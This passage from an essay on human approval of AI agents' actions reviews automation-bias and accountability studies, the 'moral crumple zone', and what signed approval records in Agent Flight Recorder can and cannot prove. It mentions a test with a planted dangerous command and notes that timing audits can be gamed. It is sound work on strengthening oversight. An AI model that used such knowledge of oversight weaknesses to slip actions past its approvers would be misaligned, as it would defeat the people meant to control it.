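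The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also made six recommendations that contradicted the gauges or map, and students followed 3.92 of them on average (65%). Students with the aid still did better overall because it was usually right.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduced these two kinds of error. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. The benefit therefore depends on what people are accountable for. An overseer whose manager asks only how fast the agents finish their work has little reason to read prompts more carefully.

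The result may not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier tested airline pilots in a similar way and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can't add much. A company's payment reviewers might be more like the pilots, and someone booking their own flight already has a reason to get the date right.

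Later studies are small and mixed. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told half of 40 participants that an interview would follow a computer game, and told the rest that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, all three of which were game results such as scores. None of the eleven measured whether people caught a machine's mistakes.

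Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check an AI system's work more. In a study by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), *Check the box!*, people chose job applicants with an AI system's help, and those who checked more chose better applicants. Warning people that the system made errors led them to check more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision didn't. *Check the box!* also describes how people can feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine, as they can when they share it with colleagues.

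A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, helps explain the mixed results. Accountability encourages careful thinking mainly when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what answer their audience wants. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. Otherwise, people may say what they think the audience wants to hear, or defend what they already did.

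A routine audit could meet more of these conditions than an investigation that begins only after a disaster, which meets few of them. If an auditor re-examined a random 2% of approvals, an overseer who answers 200 prompts a day would have about four re-examined every day, although any one wrong approval would have only a 1-in-50 chance of selection. The audits would have to take place, however, and TRUSTe did not carry out many of the annual rechecks it promised.

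The auditor should also look at refusals, or overseers may protect themselves by refusing more of everything.

None of these experiments involved a signed record. People were accountable because they expected someone to ask questions. A receipt could make that expectation more credible by stopping an operator from editing the evidence beforehand. But an ordinary log that an outsider regularly reads would probably improve oversight more than a signed log that nobody reads.

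### A signature that proves a click

A signed approval could also leave the overseer worse off. If Anthropic had used a signing system in its test with a planted dangerous command, it would have had hundreds of valid, accurate records of a person authorising that command. An investigator who took them as proof of careful review would have been wrong.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it, even if that person had little real control. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had been struggling with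 confusing automation.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's records showed that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. A camera inside the car showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert.

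The recording was useful evidence of the driver's inattention, but because the camera faced the driver, it recorded only the driver's part in the failure. Uber contributed by designing a job that depended on sustained attention, even though decades of research show that people lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails.

Signed approvals for agents could be similarly one-sided. An operator might design a prompt that nobody can understand, show it 200 times a day, and keep a signed record of every "yes". If that record protects the operator from liability, the operator has less reason to improve the prompt. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises a related concern, that a computer system can weaken its users' sense of responsibility. An overseer who thinks of approval as a formality may not feel that they have decided anything,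 even though their signature is on every approval.

This isn't a good reason to avoid keeping records, because an honest overseer may need one too. Without one, an operator could claim that the overseer had approved an action they never saw. Whom a record protects depends largely on what it contains. One that includes the exact prompt and earlier decisions could show that the prompt hid the danger, or that the overseer had refused a similar request an hour earlier.

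### Evidence of real review

The approval field in Agent Flight Recorder holds the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time of approval. The paper recommends adding a signature that ties the person to that specific action. Together, these would establish who approved what and let an investigator judge whether the prompt was adequate, but showing that the person reviewed the request would take more evidence.

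| Item in the record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt exactly as it appeared | Whether the overseer could have seen the problem | Whether they read it |
| Time between the prompt and the answer | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the prompt | Whether a slow answer involved any thought |
| Evidence that the overseer opened | Whether they looked at an invoice or earlier steps | Whether they understood it |
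| Number of prompts that day | Whether the workload allowed careful review | How carefully they reviewed this request |
| Details that the overseer entered before seeing the agent's choice | Their own view of a date, recipient or price | Their view of anything else |
| Results on planted bad requests | How often the overseer catches errors | Whether they checked this request |

Timing is better evidence that someone didn't review a prompt than that they did. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read, so someone who approved it in two seconds didn't read it properly. But someone who took a minute might have been doing something else. If overseers knew that auditors looked at timing, some would learn to wait before clicking.

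Planted requests are harder to game, because the only reliable way to pass is to catch them. But it takes many of them to estimate one person's hit rate precisely. An overseer who catches nine out of ten could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A company could use the whole team's results to fix its prompts before blaming anyone.

The best evidence about a single decision is a detail the user entered before seeing the agent's choice, because it records what they wanted.

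All of this means monitoring approvers more closely, and many would reasonably object if only their employer could see the results. Giving them their own copy of the record, including the prompt and the day's workload, would let them use it in their defence. It would also make it harder for the operator to present the signature without that context.
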